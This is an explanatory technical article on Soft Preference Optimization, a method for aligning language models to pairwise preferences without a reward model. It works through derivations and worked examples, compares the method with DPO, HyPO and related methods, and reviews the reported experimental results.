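# Soft Preference Optimization: aligning a language model to an expert's distribution without a reward model

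## Learning from comparisons, and the case for DPO

Soft Preference Optimization (SPO) is a method for fine-tuning a language model on comparisons between pairs of answers, without first training a separate model to score them. Arsalan Sharifnassab and coauthors proposed it in *Soft Preference Optimization* (April 2024), which Transactions on Machine Learning Research published in 2026 with Sharifnassab, Salehkaleybar and Schuurmans as authors. SPO is an alternative to Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), an earlier and far more common method for the same task, and most of its design choices depart from DPO's.

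### Comparisons and rewards

Given a prompt x, a language model defines a probability distribution π(y|x) over possible answers y. Researchers call a model viewed this way a policy. Preference training normally starts from a model that has learned to follow instructions by imitating example answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning. A frozen copy of this starting model serves as the reference model, π_ref.

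To build a preference dataset, developers collect prompts, have a model (often the reference model) write two answers to each, and ask raters which answer is better. The raters may be people or another language model. Each entry holds only the prompt x, the preferred answer y_w (w for winner) and the rejected answer y_l (l for loser). It doesn't include a score for either answer, how much better the preferred answer is, or whether a second rater would have agreed. Since raters often disagree, the usual approach is to treat each label as one draw from an underlying probability, p(y1 ≻ y2 | x), that a rater picks y1 over y2.

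The Bradley-Terry model is an assumption about where that probability comes from. It gives every answer a numerical reward r(y|x) and makes the preference depend on the difference:

p(y1 ≻ y2 | x) = σ( r(y1|x) − r(y2|x) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. If answer A has reward 1 and answer B has reward 0, a rater picks A with probability σ(1), about 73%. A gap of 3 would raise this to 95%, and a gap of 0 would lower it to 50%. Rewards of 101 and 100 also give 73%, so we can't determine the absolute level of the rewards from comparisons. DPO's derivation depends on this property.

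The assumption is strong. In their survey of preference-learning methods, *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, Raheja and Pochhi (2026) point out that human preferences can run in a circle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. No assignment of rewards can reproduce that pattern. Different raters also want different things, and no one can recover the separate groups from pairwise comparisons alone.

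### The two-stage method and its optimum

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns such a dataset into a trained policy in two stages. In the first, developers train a reward model r_φ, a network that takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a number. They fit it to the comparisons by minimizing

−E[ log σ( r_φ(y_w|x) − r_φ(y_l|x) ) ],

where E is the average over the preference dataset. This is ordinary maximum likelihood under Bradley-Terry. If the network already scores the winner 1 point above the loser, the pair contributes a loss of 0.31; if it scores the winner 1 point below, the pair contributes 1.31.

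In the second stage, developers freeze the reward model and look for the policy that maximizes

E[ r(y|x) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here the average runs over prompts and over answers sampled from the policy itself. The second term is the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π(y|x) · log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ).

The KL divergence of the policy from the reference model is zero when the two distributions are the same, and it grows as the policy puts more probability on answers that the reference model would rarely give. The coefficient β sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence.

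The penalty is needed because the reward model is reliable only near the kind of answers it was trained on. Without the penalty, optimization can find strange answers that score well but are bad. Raheja and Pochhi add that the penalty also preserves variety in the answers. The second stage takes a lot of computation, mostly because of the sampling. Throughout training, the model has to generate fresh answers, the reward model has to score them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm, typically Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), has to adjust the policy. Raheja and Pochhi describe PPO as notoriously unstable and say it needs careful tuning and several copies of the model. Any mistake in the reward model also passes into the policy.

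Yet the objective has an exact solution that anyone can write down. Nathan Lambert, in *Lecture 6*, of his 2026 course on RLHF, goes through the algebra slowly; in outline it runs as follows. For a single prompt, the quantity to maximize is the policy's average of r(y|x) − β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ). Dividing by β and flipping the sign turns this into a minimization, and folding the reward into the logarithm gives the policy's average of

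log( π(y|x) / [ π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(y|x)/β ) ] ).

This would be a KL divergence if the expression in square brackets were a probability distribution. It does not sum to one over all answers, so divide it by its sum, Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(y|x)/β ). The objective is now a genuine KL divergence plus a constant that does not depend on the policy. A KL divergence reaches its minimum, zero, only when the two distributions are equal. The best policy is therefore

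π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(y|x)/β ) / Z(x).

The formula multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by a factor that grows with the answer's reward, then rescales the results so that they sum to one. β controls how strong this reweighting is. Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, A with reward 1 and B with reward 0, and the reference model gives A 20% of the time.

| β | Probability of A under the best policy |
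|---|---|
| 10 | 22% |
| 1 | 40% |
| 0.5 | 65% |
| 0.1 | 99.98% |

At β = 10, the trained model's probabilities stay close to the reference model's. At β = 0.1, the reference model has little effect and nearly all the probability goes to A, the higher-reward answer, although raters in this example pick A over B only 73% of the time.

### How DPO removes the reward model

Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, used this formula in the opposite direction. If a reward function determines the best policy, then a policy also determines the reward function for which it would be best, up to a constant for each prompt. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

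log π(y|x) = log π_ref(y|x) + r(y|x)/β − log Z(x),

and solving for the reward gives

r(y|x) = β · log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β · log Z(x).

The obstacle is Z(x), a sum over every answer the model could possibly write, which nobody can compute. But Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two rewards, and both answers respond to the same prompt. The term β log Z(x) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and it cancels:

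p(y1 ≻ y2 | x) = σ( β log( π(y1|x) / π_ref(y1|x) ) − β log( π(y2|x) / π_ref(y2|x) ) ).

The two-answer example confirms this. At β = 1, the best policy moves A from 20% to about 40.5%, a log-ratio of 0.70, and B from 80% to about 59.5%, a log-ratio of −0.30. The difference is 1, the original reward gap, and σ(1) gives the 73%.

What remains is to fit this expression to the dataset by maximum likelihood, exactly as the first stage of RLHF does, with the policy's log-ratios standing where the reward model's scores stood. The result is the DPO loss:

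L_DPO = −E[ log σ( β log( π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) − β log( π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ) ) ].

Computing the loss takes four numbers per pair, the log-probabilities of each answer under the policy and under the reference model. Lambert's implementation is four lines of code. Each training step raises the log-probability of y_w and lowers that of y_l, with a weight that depends on how badly the policy misorders the pair relative to the reference model. At the start of training the policy and the reference model are identical, so both log-ratios are zero and every pair gets a weight of one half. The weight then shrinks towards zero for pairs that the policy learns to fit.

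The DPO loss has no KL term, but β still controls how far the policy moves from the reference model, as it did in RLHF, with larger values keeping it closer. A pair that raters split 73 to 27 corresponds to a reward gap of 1, so at the optimum the two log-ratios must differ by 1/β. With β = 0.5, the value Rafailov and colleagues chose for summarization, this changes the reference model's odds between the two answers by a factor of about 7. With β = 0.1, their default elsewhere, the factor is about 22,000. A real run may pass over the data only once and end far from that optimum. Lambert notes that the dataset and the chosen β fix the distance in advance, whereas some reinforcement-learning runs adjust the strength of the penalty during training.

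### The case for DPO

Rafailov and colleagues describe reinforcement learning from human feedback as complex and often unstable. DPO replaces it with a single supervised stage, similar to training a classifier. The model generates no answers during training, no reinforcement-learning loop is needed, and there is much less to tune. In their experiments, DPO controlled the sentiment of generated text better than PPO and matched or improved on existing methods in summarization and single-turn dialogue.

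The theoretical argument for DPO is that the simplification loses nothing in principle, because DPO and the two-stage method share the same optimum. *Soft Preference Optimization* accepts this result under three conditions: the Bradley-Terry model holds, the preference dataset is unlimited, and the language model can represent any distribution over answers, as if it stored a separate adjustable probability for each one.

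How useful the equivalence is in practice depends largely on the second condition. If the data compare every answer with every other, the loss fixes all the differences between log-ratios, which determines the whole policy because probabilities must sum to one. A real dataset compares only a few of the vast number of possible answers to each prompt. For each pair, the loss then constrains only the gap between the two log-ratios, and training can widen that gap while both answers become less probable, provided the rejected answer's probability falls faster. Lambert shows this in a DPO run on a small Olmo model, where the probability of the preferred answers drifts down as the gap grows. Raheja and Pochhi observe that DPO satisfies the KL constraint at the optimal solution but does not enforce it during training, and they take this to be the reason DPO overfits more easily than PPO.

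DPO is widely used despite these weaknesses. When it came out in May 2023, many groups were struggling to reproduce RLHF in the open, and most supposedly aligned open models had only had supervised fine-tuning. Researchers didn't find data and settings that worked for DPO, in particular surprisingly low learning rates, until about that autumn. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, lists Zephyr-β, Llama 3 Instruct, Tülu 3 and Nemotron 4 340B among the models later trained with DPO or a variant of it. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization*, call it the "de facto standard" for preference training on a fixed set of comparisons. It is now often a middle stage of training. In the *WildTrace* (2026) experiments on the open Olmo 3 models, for example, it comes after supervised fine-tuning and before reinforcement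 learning.

Sharifnassab and his coauthors object in *Soft Preference Optimization* that DPO drifts towards a single answer per prompt as β approaches zero, and that it applies regularization only to the answers in the preference dataset.

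## The SPO preference loss and how soft it makes the model

The SPO objective is the sum of a preference loss, which fits the comparisons without using the reference model, and a KL regularizer, which keeps the policy near the reference model. DPO does both in one expression with one parameter, β. In SPO, an exponent α in the preference loss sets how evenly the model spreads probability over its answers.

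### From answer probabilities to a loss

Suppose a model answers the same prompt many times, and we discard every answer except two particular ones, y1 and y2. The expected share of y1 among those that remain is

P_π(y1 ≻ y2 | x) = π(y1|x) / ( π(y1|x) + π(y2|x) ).

*Soft Preference Optimization* treats this conditional probability as the model's preference between the two answers. A model that writes y1 with probability 0.03 and y2 with probability 0.01 has a 75% preference for y1, even though it rarely writes either.

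The natural way to train such a model is to minimize the average of −log P_π(y_w ≻ y_l | x), so that its preferences come to agree with the raters' labels. SPO generalizes this by raising each probability to a power α > 0:

L_pref = −(1/α) · E[ log( π(y_w|x)^α / ( π(y_w|x)^α + π(y_l|x)^α ) ) ].

Setting α = 1 recovers the plain version. A gradient step moves the model's parameters in the direction

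E[ w · ( ∇ log π(y_w|x) − ∇ log π(y_l|x) ) ], where w = π(y_l|x)^α / ( π(y_w|x)^α + π(y_l|x)^α ).

The weight w is the model's preference for the rejected answer, computed after raising the answer probabilities to the power α. As in DPO, it shrinks as the model learns to fit the pair. The factor 1/α cancels the α that differentiation brings down, so a small exponent doesn't by itself shrink the updates.

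A small α makes the trained model sharper because the exponent α flattens the model's probabilities before the loss compares them with the labels, so the underlying probabilities have to be more extreme to match. To reproduce a 73% preference, the better answer must be about 2.7 times as likely as the worse one under the policy at α = 1, and about 22,000 times as likely at α = 0.1.

### Where the loss has its minimum

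Theorem 1 of the paper identifies the optimum under three conditions. The Bradley-Terry model holds with rewards r. Every pair of answers can occur in the data, with each order in its Bradley-Terry proportion. And the model is tabular, meaning that it stores a separate adjustable probability for every answer. The loss then has a unique minimizer,

π(y|x) = exp( r(y|x)/α ) / Σ_y' exp( r(y'|x)/α ),

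or softmax(r/α) for short, and no other point where training could stall.

The proof follows the negative gradient in infinitesimally small steps. For each answer, take the target probability divided by the policy's current probability. Call this ratio a for one answer and b for another. The rate at which the policy approaches the target depends on a sum over all pairs of answers, and each pair contributes a positive weight times

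( a^α − b^α ) · ( a − b ).

Raising numbers to a positive power preserves their order, so the two factors always have the same sign and no pair pushes the policy away from the target. The sum reaches zero only when all the ratios are equal, and the policy then equals the target because both sets of probabilities sum to one. This guarantee doesn't extend to a neural network, because it adjusts many answers at once through shared parameters.

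For example, a prompt might have three possible answers, A, B and C, with rewards 2, 1 and 0. The reference model generates them 10%, 30% and 60% of the time.

| Loss at its optimum | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPO preference loss, α = 2 | 51% | 31% | 19% |
| SPO preference loss, α = 1 | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| SPO preference loss, α = 0.5 | 87% | 12% | 2% |
| SPO preference loss, α = 0.1 | 99.995% | 0.005% | about 0 |
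| DPO, β = 1 | 34% | 38% | 28% |
| DPO, β = 0.1 | 99.99% | 0.01% | about 0 |

The row for α = 1 is the expert distribution, softmax(r). Its probabilities for A and B are in the ratio 73 to 27, the same as the raters' preferences. DPO at β = 1 generates B more often than A, although raters prefer A, because the reference model generated B three times as often. No value of β would give DPO the expert distribution here, because its optimum always includes the reference probabilities as a factor.

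SPO can also give each pair a weight μ, such as one that is smaller when the current policy is very unlikely to write either answer. Theorem 2 shows that the optimum stays the same for any positive weight that does not depend on which answer won, as long as no gradient flows through the weight. Theorems 3 and 4 cover raters who pick the best of n answers or rank all n. The best-of-n loss raises each answer's probability to the power α and divides the winner's result by the sum over all n answers. The ranking loss repeats this for the answers that remain after each pick. The optimum of both losses is again softmax(r/α).

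### Determinism in DPO and in SPO

*Soft Preference Optimization* presents the adjustable α as an advantage over DPO, with its drift towards a single answer at small β. Some algebra weakens that contrast. Dividing the top and bottom of SPO's fraction by π(y_w|x)^α gives

L_pref = −(1/α) · E[ log σ( α log π(y_w|x) − α log π(y_l|x) ) ].

If DPO used a uniform reference model, which gives every answer the same probability, the two reference terms in its loss would cancel. With β = α, the loss would then be the expression above without the factor 1/α, which does not change where the minimum lies. SPO's preference loss is therefore equivalent to DPO's loss with a uniform reference, and it sharpens the model as α goes to zero just as DPO does as β goes to zero. The paper describes the small-α limit as a deterministic model "akin to DPO". Its objection to DPO compares DPO as β goes to zero with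 SPO at a fixed α.

Unlike DPO, SPO has a separate setting for softness, α. In DPO, raising β makes the policy less extreme in following the rewards but also pulls it towards the reference model, while lowering β pushes it towards giving only the single best answer. In SPO, a user can keep α at 1 and weaken the regularizer, and under the theorem's conditions the policy approaches softmax(r).

The loss itself had appeared about three months earlier, in *Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2024). Xu, Sharaf and colleagues were training translation models and wanted to avoid the memory and time that DPO needs to run a second model, the reference. They replaced it with a uniform reference and justified this as an approximation to DPO. They proved that if the reference were an ideal policy that generates exactly the preferred translations, the uniform-reference loss would be an upper bound on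 the DPO loss, up to a constant. This assumption is unusual because the reference is normally the starting model. They also added a term that raises the likelihood of the preferred answers. Trained on 22,000 sentence pairs, their 13-billion-parameter model matched or exceeded GPT-4 and the winners of the WMT translation competition on several test sets. This result is for the combined objective, so it is only indirect evidence about the loss shared with SPO. SPO adds a derivation that needs no approximation to DPO, and the theorem about the optimum.

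### Whether the loss assumes a reward

Minimizing SPO's preference loss is maximum likelihood under Bradley-Terry, with the policy's scaled log-probability, α log π(y|x), as the reward. Substituting this reward into the loss that trains RLHF's reward model gives α times SPO's preference loss. Although the SPO loss can be defined without mentioning rewards, this equivalence weakens the SPO paper's claim that, unlike RLHF and DPO, its method does not rely on the existence of underlying rewards.

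The substitution doesn't restrict the rewards either, because adding a constant for each prompt turns any reward function into a scaled log-probability. SPO can therefore represent exactly the preferences that Bradley-Terry can. If a policy prefers A to B with probability 73% and B to C with probability 73%, it must prefer A to C with probability 88%, because the odds multiply. Raters' preferences don't have to follow this pattern and may even be cyclic. When they don't follow it, SPO finds the closest fit that Bradley-Terry allows. DPO can also be trained on such data and has the same limitation, so SPO is no more independent of rewards than DPO is.

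### Reasons to want a softer model, and reasons not to

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, make a fuller case for a separate softness parameter. They note that practitioners usually set β between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises the raters' preference probabilities to a power between 10 and 100. This erases minority views on political questions, and the model may try the same approach on every attempt at a hard geometry problem when another would have worked.

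Their remedy, Soft Preference Learning, splits the KL penalty into its two components. An entropy bonus with weight α rewards variety, and a cross-entropy penalty with weight β discourages answers that are improbable under the reference model. The optimum is

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^(β/α) · exp( r(y|x)/α ).

Setting α = β gives DPO, and setting β = 0 gives the optimum of SPO's preference loss. In the three-answer example, α = 1 with β = 0.1 gives probabilities of about 64%, 26% and 10%, which are close to the expert distribution but shifted slightly toward the reference model's.

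Slocum and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on HH-RLHF, a public preference dataset, and asked it for 100 two-sentence stories about a doctor and a relative. The DPO model kept reusing one doctor's name. Raising its sampling temperature to 1.4, which evens out the probabilities of each token, made the stories more varied but also produced many non-words. Soft Preference Learning with α set to twice β gave a similar gain in variety with much less damage. They also report higher accuracy on difficult mathematics problems when the model gets repeated attempts, and better-calibrated confidence on multiple-choice questions. These results are good evidence that softness is worth controlling separately, although they come from a method that keeps the reference model in its loss.

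*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) pursues the same target within two-stage RLHF. It argues that KL regularization causes a bias, whose extreme case it calls "preference collapse". It instead proposes "preference matching" regularization, so that the policy's answer probabilities match the reward model's preference probabilities. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the target policy is again softmax(r).

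Matching the raters is less attractive when their disagreement is noise. In HH-RLHF, raters disagree 37% of the time, and Slocum and colleagues cite work that attributes much of this to random error. A policy at α = 1 would reproduce the errors in proportion. A sharper policy acts more like a majority vote and filters some of them out. Slocum and colleagues found the best results between α = β and α = 1, and suggest noise as one reason quality fell at higher values.

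### Pairs with a single label

All of these optima depend on the data showing how often raters would choose each answer. In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) examine DPO when the data don't show this. Suppose raters would prefer y1 to y2 80% of the time, but the dataset contains only one label for the pair, and it favors y1, so the observed preference is 100%. Bradley-Terry can match that only with an infinite reward gap, and the optimal policy then gives y2 zero probability, whatever the value of β. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that two-stage RLHF suffers less in practice because the reward model underfits, so its reward gaps stay finite.

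SPO's preference loss has the same weakness. Let d be log π(y_w|x) − log π(y_l|x). A pair with one label contributes −(1/α) log σ(αd), which keeps falling as d grows, so it has no finite minimum for any positive α. A larger α only makes the gradient shrink sooner. At d = 5, the weight w is 0.7% for α = 1 and 38% for α = 0.1.

Long sampled answers almost never recur, so nearly every pair in a real dataset has only one label. Any softness therefore has to come from similar pairs with opposite labels that share the network's parameters, from stopping early, or from the regularizer. Filtering the data makes this problem worse. For its story-writing experiment, the first version of *Soft Preference Optimization* used GPT-3.5 to judge each of 500,000 pairs twice, with the order reversed, and kept the roughly 100,000 on which both judgments agreed by a clear margin. This is a sensible way to remove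 noise, but it also removes the close calls that softmax(r) is supposed to reproduce.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues propose a different loss, Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), which replaces the logistic function with a squared error. A single label then sets a finite target for the gap between the two log-ratios to the reference model. This target is 1/(2τ), where τ plays the role of β. At τ = 0.1 the target is 5, which changes the reference model's odds by a factor of about 150.

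### The values of α in the experiments

The expert distribution in the paper's subtitle is the case α = 1, which none of the 2024 experiments used. In the paper's first version, the search over α ran from 0.003 to 0.1. In the later version, it covered 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 for instruction following, while the story experiments used only 0.001. Under Theorem 1, these values correspond to very sharp distributions. At α = 0.001, a response preferred 73% of the time should be e^1000 times as likely under the model as the alternative.

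Real answers are long, though, and a small α may be needed just to keep the loss responsive. If each token has a probability of about 0.4, a 200-token answer has a log-probability of about −183 and a 160-token answer about −147, a gap of about 37 that comes from length alone. At α = 1, w is about 10^−16 when raters prefer the shorter answer, so the model learns almost nothing from the pair, and w is practically 1 when they prefer the longer one. At α = 0.01, the two weights are 0.41 and 0.59, so both kinds of pair contribute. DPO doesn't have this difficulty at the start of training, because it measures each answer against the reference model and every gap begins at zero.

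The low values of α mean that the experiments don't test whether SPO can recover an expert distribution. They don't prove that the trained models were nearly deterministic, because a short run stops far from the optimum, and a log-probability gap of 100, the target for a 73% preference at α = 0.01, is plausible between two long answers.

Softmax(r) over every possible string may also be an undesirable target. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens there are about 10^450 strings of 100 tokens, nearly all of them gibberish. Suppose raters prefer a sensible answer to gibberish 99.99% of the time. Under Bradley-Terry, each sensible answer is then only about 10,000 times as probable as each nonsensical one. Even if 10^40 of the strings were sensible, gibberish would take practically all of the probability at α = 1. At α = 0.001 the factor of 10,000 becomes 10^4,000, so the sensible answers take nearly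 all of the probability, but the distribution among them becomes extremely sharp. DPO avoids the problem at any β because its optimum includes the reference model's probabilities as a factor, and these are tiny for gibberish. SPO's preference loss has no such factor, and a dataset of fluent answers provides no evidence against gibberish, so the KL regularizer has to keep the policy away from it.

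## The regularizer on the model's own outputs, and the reported results

SPO also differs from DPO in which answers it uses to penalize the policy for moving away from the reference model. DPO's loss uses reference probabilities only for answers in the preference dataset. SPO adds a separate term, β · KL(π ‖ π_ref), to its preference loss and estimates it on answers the model generates during training, whether or not the dataset contains similar ones.

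*Soft Preference Optimization* makes two objections to DPO's regularization, which applies only to answers in the dataset. First, the dataset already shows the model what to fit, so pulling the model towards the reference model on those same answers works against the goal of training. Second, the dataset covers a tiny part of what the model could write, and the DPO loss doesn't penalize changes elsewhere, so the model's other outputs may drift until they become incoherent.

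Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C, and the dataset compares only A with B. The DPO loss then depends on the policy only through the ratio of π(A) to π(B). A policy that gives A 60%, B 30% and C 10% has the same loss as one that gives A 2%, B 1% and C 97%. If C is gibberish, the second policy is useless. A KL penalty on the policy's own outputs would distinguish the two, because 97% of the second policy's samples would be an answer the reference model almost never writes.

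### How much of the answer space the data must cover

A defender of DPO can reply that when the data compare every answer with every other, DPO has the same optimum as RLHF, so its optimum reflects the full KL penalty. In the example, comparisons involving C would fix C's probability too. The disagreement is therefore about data that leave some answers out.

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, analyze coverage for data sampled from the reference model. Global coverage means that the ratio π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) never exceeds some constant C for any policy under consideration. If it holds, and the reward implied by the DPO policy has a mean squared error of ε on the reference model's answers, then the policy falls short of the optimum by at most a constant multiple of C√ε. They prove that no such guarantee is possible without global coverage.

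The counterexample has three answers, and the reference model gives the third zero probability. If the DPO policy's implied rewards for the first two are each 0.01 too low, then at β = 0.1 their probabilities are multiplied by e^(−0.1), or about 0.905. Probabilities must sum to one, so the remaining 9.5% goes to the third answer. This makes the KL divergence from the reference model infinite, although the policy is almost perfectly accurate on the answers in the data.

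Two-stage RLHF avoids this because it penalizes the KL divergence on the policy's own samples. If the reward model's outputs stay between −R and R, the trained policy's divergence from the reference model can't exceed 2R/β. Coverage then has to hold only for policies within that distance, which Song and colleagues call local coverage. The constant in the guarantee is never larger than the global coverage constant and may be far smaller, but they warn that it can still be exponentially large.

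This supports SPO's objection, with some qualifications. The proof shows that a bad policy can fit the data, but not that training would find it. Global coverage also technically always holds for a real language model, because the model gives every string some probability. But if any policy is allowed, C must be at least as large as the number of possible answers, which makes the guarantee useless. Raheja and Pochhi summarize the result as showing that online methods need coverage only of the optimal policy. Song and colleagues prove less than this, and they conjecture that it is false for standard RLHF.

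Their paper also has a result that counts against SPO's objection. When training makes both answers in a pair less probable, the lost probability must go to other answers, often outside the dataset. Song and colleagues give an example in which the best answer is missing from the dataset, and DPO correctly shifts probability towards it because the model generalizes between similar answers. The model improves on the dataset through some of this drift, so a penalty on drift has to be weak enough to allow it.

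### Adding the online penalty to DPO

From this analysis Song and colleagues derive Hybrid Preference Optimization (HyPO), which they proposed in June 2024, about five weeks after SPO. It minimizes

L_DPO + λ · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

with the DPO loss computed on the dataset and the KL term on fresh samples from the current model. The samples need no labels. HyPO and SPO share the global penalty, but HyPO keeps the reference model inside the preference loss as well. Because DPO and HyPO differ only in the added term, comparing them isolates the effect of the global regularizer better than comparing DPO with SPO does.

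The main test used TL;DR, a dataset of summaries of Reddit posts. Song and colleagues trained Pythia models of two sizes for one pass over the data, with three random seeds, and used GPT-4 to judge the models' summaries.

| Model | Method | Win rate (standard deviation) | KL from the reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | DPO | 42.2% (2.5) | 44.9 |
| Pythia 1.4B | HyPO | 46.4% (2.4) | 27.1 |
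| Pythia 2.8B | DPO | 44.4% (0.4) | 69.0 |
| Pythia 2.8B | HyPO | 50.5% (1.9) | 49.0 |

KL fell by far more than it varied between seeds. The gain in win rate is clear for the larger model and less certain for the smaller one. PPO still had higher win rates than HyPO. When Song and colleagues trained the 2.8B model for five passes, HyPO also stayed closer to the reference model than DPO did.

They then trained the last four layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which gives a model instructions and compares its answers with a baseline's, the length-controlled win rate was 26.0% before training, 28.4% after DPO and 30.7% after HyPO. On MT-Bench, a two-turn conversation test scored out of 10, DPO lowered the average from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO kept it at 8.09. Averages over five knowledge and reasoning tests hardly differed.

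There is good evidence that an online KL term keeps a DPO-trained model closer to its starting point, and some evidence that it improves the answers. The other half of SPO's objection is that the reference terms inside the DPO loss do harm, and these experiments don't show that.

### The training loop and what it costs

SPO has to generate text during training, which DPO avoids. A forward pass through the network can score a whole existing answer at once, but writing a new answer takes one pass per token. To limit this cost, SPO generates a batch only occasionally and reuses it:

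1. Every T steps, sample a batch of answers from the current model and store it. In the story experiments T was 8 and the batch held 32 stories.
2. At each step, take a batch of comparisons and compute the preference loss.
3. Compute the KL term, token by token, on the stored answers.
4. Add the two, with weight β on the KL term, and update the model.

For each stored answer, the KL term is

Σ_τ Σ_s π(s | x, y_<τ) · log( π(s | x, y_<τ) / π_ref(s | x, y_<τ) ),

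where τ runs over positions in the answer, y_<τ is the text before position τ, and s runs over every token in the vocabulary. At each position, the formula compares the two models' whole distributions over the next token. The network computes these distributions anyway, so the inner sum costs almost nothing.

A simpler estimate would use only the token the policy sampled. Suppose the policy chooses between two tokens with equal probability, while the reference model assigns them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The log-ratio is −0.59 for the first token and 1.61 for the second. The simpler estimate jumps between these values, whereas the inner sum always gives their average, 0.51.

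This lower-variance formula still averages to the correct KL divergence over fresh samples, but its gradient is biased. An early token can lead into a passage where the two models disagree strongly, and the exact gradient of the KL divergence would make that token less likely. SPO's update ignores this effect and adjusts each position as if the text before it were fixed. Reusing the batch adds a second error, since by the eighth step the samples come from a slightly outdated model. *Soft Preference Optimization* reports that in practice the lower variance outweighed the bias. HyPO instead uses the log-ratio of the whole sampled answer, which accounts for later tokens but is noisier.

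Soft Preference Optimization lists the computation needed for sampling as SPO's main limitation, though it calls the overhead negligible in its experiments. That is believable for the story task, where training scored 256 stories from the dataset at each step and generated 32 new ones every 8 steps, an average of only 4 per step. Every training run finished within five hours on a single GPU. Sampling long answers from a large model would take much more computation. The overhead is also low because few samples are drawn, which makes rare outputs easy to miss. If the model writes some kind of bad answer 1% of the time, a batch of 32 has only about a 28% chance of containing one.

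### What the full objective converges to

Theorem 1, with its optimum at softmax(r/α), covers the preference loss alone. Adding the KL term moves the optimum. Take a prompt with two answers, A and B, where raters prefer A 80% of the time, and let p be the policy's probability of A. With α = 1 and a reference model that gives each answer 50%, setting the derivative of the full objective to zero gives

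0.8 − p = β · p(1 − p) · log( p / (1 − p) ).

The left side is the distance from the raters' preference, and it is zero only if β is zero or the raters are evenly split. The table gives the solutions, along with those for a reference model that favors B by 80 to 20.

| Objective | p with an even reference | p with a reference favoring B |
|---|---|---|
| SPO preference loss alone, α = 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
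| Full SPO, α = 1, β = 0.1 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Full SPO, α = 1, β = 1 | 0.66 | 0.48 |
| DPO, β = 1 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| DPO, β = 0.1 | above 0.999 | above 0.999 |

The same β doesn't give the same strength of regularization in the two methods, so the rows can't be used to rank them. They do show that the first objection to DPO also applies to SPO. A model trained on a prompt will also generate answers like those in the dataset, and the global penalty affects these too. SPO reaches the expert distribution only as β goes to zero, and at that point nothing regularizes the answers outside the data.

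At α = 1, the KL term helps with pairs that have a single label, for which the preference loss alone has no finite minimum. If that label favors A and the reference model gives A and B equal probability, the full objective is minimized at odds of about 3.6 to 1 for A when β = 1, and about 22,000 to 1 when β = 0.1.

The experiments used much smaller exponents, at which the KL term has less effect in this example. With raters split 80 to 20, α = 0.01 and β = 0.1, the optimum gives B a probability of about 10^−60, practically the same as without the penalty. The KL divergence from an even split between two answers cannot exceed log 2, so the penalty adds at most 0.07, while the preference loss falls by about 19 from the even split to its minimum. Real prompts have many plausible answers, and collapsing onto a single long one produces a KL divergence far above log 2. How soft a trained model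 is at these settings therefore depends on β, the length of the answers and the length of training, as well as on α.

### The experiments

The April 2024 version of *Soft Preference Optimization* tested SPO on a story-writing task with a small model. By October 2024, the paper also included story experiments with ranked and best-of-n data, and instruction-following experiments with a 7-billion-parameter model. The figures below come from the 2024 versions, not the 2026 journal version.

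The first story experiment aimed to make a 110-million-parameter model write stories suited to high-school readers. The model had been trained on TinyStories, a synthetic collection of stories for children aged three and four. GPT-3.5 Turbo labeled the roughly 100,000 filtered pairs and also judged the trained models. Each evaluation used 1,000 pairs of stories, with one story in each pair from the trained model and the other from the starting model.

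The later story experiments used GPT-4o in both roles. The authors generated 100,000 stories, grouped them in fours, and had GPT-4o rank each group twice, with the stories in reverse order the second time. They kept only the 5,000 of 25,000 groups whose two rankings were consistent. The baselines here included S-DPO, a version of DPO that compares one preferred answer with several rejected ones. For instruction following, the authors trained Llama2-7B on AlpacaFarm, a public testbed for preference training.

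| Experiment | SPO win rate | Other methods |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, pairs (April 2024) | 72% | DPO 68% |
| Stories, pairs (2024 revision) | 73.4% | DPO 68.9%, IPO 68.4%, SLiC-HF 61% |
| AlpacaFarm, pairs | 61.63% (60.83% without the weights μ) | DPO 59.16% |
| Stories, rankings of four | 68.5% | DPO-type baseline 67.0% |
| Stories, best of n | 70.5% | DPO-type baseline 66.0% |

Like SPO, SLiC-HF adds a regularizer to a separate preference loss, but its regularizer uses a fixed set of stories generated by the reference model.

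SPO is ahead in every row, but several of the leads are small. A win rate measured on 1,000 pairs has a standard error of about 1.5 points, and the difference between two such rates has a standard error of about 2 points. The 1.5-point lead on ranked data is well within that noise. The leads of 4 to 4.5 points on the other story tasks are about twice the standard error. On AlpacaFarm, a gap of 2.5 points would be about twice its standard error with about 3,000 prompts, if the two methods' errors are independent.

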